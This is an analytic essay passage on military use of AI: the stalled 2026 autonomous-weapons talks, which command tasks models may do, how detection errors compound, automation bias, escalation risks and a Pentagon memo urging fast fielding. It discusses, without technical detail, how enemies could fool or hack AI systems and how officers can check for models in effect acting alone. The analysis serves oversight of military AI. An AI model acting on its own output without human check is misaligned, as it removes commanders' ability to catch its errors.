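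No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them. In November 2026 the 128 states in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva but failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Russia rejected the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), so the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition. Three days before the conference ended, the Red Cross had called on states to preserve meaningful human control over force (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

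### Whether the layer or the role matters more

A rule that allows deep models in low layers and bars them from high layers does not fit these six tasks well. It would let a detector choose targets without further limits, but would exclude ammunition forecasts and draft plans. Its results fully match those of the seven-question test only on authorising force, and partly match them on attack warning.

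Errors in the low layers also spread upwards. If a briefing relies on 40 detections, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 55 per cent. Falsely detecting a bridging company can change the whole assessment, whereas miscounting one truck in a total of 40 hardly matters. Analysts therefore need to check important detections while they still have the image.

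The rule has some merit. Higher decisions tend to be rarer, their results take longer to appear and their mistakes do more harm, so a task's layer roughly predicts several of the answers in the table. An army with no time to study each task could reasonably follow the rule.

Eckersley's criterion, whether an enemy can influence the input, is a better guide. It correctly allows a model to forecast the army's own consumption but not to interpret images from a camera pointed at the enemy. Applied strictly, it would also rule out using a model to criticise plans, because the model reads intelligence reports, which an enemy can influence. But if a false report stops the model from objecting to a bad plan, the staff is no worse off than without the model, provided officers still check plans as carefully as before. The same report can do more harm if a model acts on it alone, because the model can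 move troops.

A model's role can change without anyone deciding to change it. If officers accept every proposal, perhaps because of automation bias, the model is in effect acting alone. Annett and Giordano, in *artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, see the spread of commercial language models through the Pentagon's networks as a shift in decision-making authority. An army can check for this by comparing the share of proposals in which audits find serious errors with the share that officers reject. If audits find serious errors in 2 per cent of proposals but officers reject only 0.1 per cent, they are accepting at least 95 per cent of the seriously flawed ones.

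### Restraint, tested use and speed

In 2018, Eckersley argued for restraint because of the risks of hacking and accidental war, as well as the risk of models being fooled. Someone who hacks one automated gun, for example, may be able to hack every gun that runs the same software. Eckersley wanted armed forces to discuss such dangers with their rivals and agree on ways to prevent accidental wars.

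Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim of CSET also worry about escalation. CSET's *Summary of "Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage"* lists three ways it could happen. An attack on an AI system could have unintended effects. A badly trained or insecure system could mislead leaders about a crisis. And a state that discovers a breach in an important system might doubt that its forces would survive an attack, and strike while it still can. Hoffman and Kim want armed forces to limit AI's part in decisions rather than give it up, so that people keep using their own judgement. They also want senior leaders to take part in testing the systems they will depend on. This case rests on reasoning about crises, since no known war has started this way.

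Another group at CSET takes a middle position and accepts decision-support systems within a scope that an army has defined and tested. The group asks whether users understand what the system is for, whether the training data supports its conclusions, and what people and software can do together under actual conditions. It recommends that commanders specify when and where their staffs may use a system. It also recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination, that units regularly renew their certification, and that a designated officer record errors and near misses.

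This approach closely matches the seven-question test, but it is harder to apply to language models. An officer can use the same chat window to forecast ammunition needs, draft a plan and estimate the chance of war. Certifying the model as a whole therefore means little, and an army would have to approve each task separately and block or flag any task it has not approved. CSET itself warns that flexible systems without clear uses can confuse operators.

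The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, argued in a memorandum signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 9 January that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". New commercial models are to reach users within 30 days of public release. One project is to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). The memorandum lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use".

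The policy has accelerated since then. In June, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon had set deadlines for organising the new command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

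There are good arguments for fielding models quickly. An enemy changes its camouflage and tactics, so a model that spends two years in testing may be out of date when it arrives. Slow and tired staffs also get people killed. The memorandum calls for field experiments with feedback within days, and an army would discover through them that a detector fails in snow.

Learning by use works when people can soon see errors and undo them. It suits ammunition forecasts well but attack warning poorly, because years without an attack would look like success whether or not the model could recognise one. The memorandum also requires measuring how often people use a system, but this does not show whether the system's advice was right.

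The 30-day target also conflicts with serious testing against deception, since DARPA's red team planned about nine months of it for each type of vehicle. An army could partly resolve this conflict by letting a new model draft and criticise plans within 30 days, since officers can reject what it writes. It would keep using the older, tested version of the detector that proposes targets until the new version had passed the same trials.
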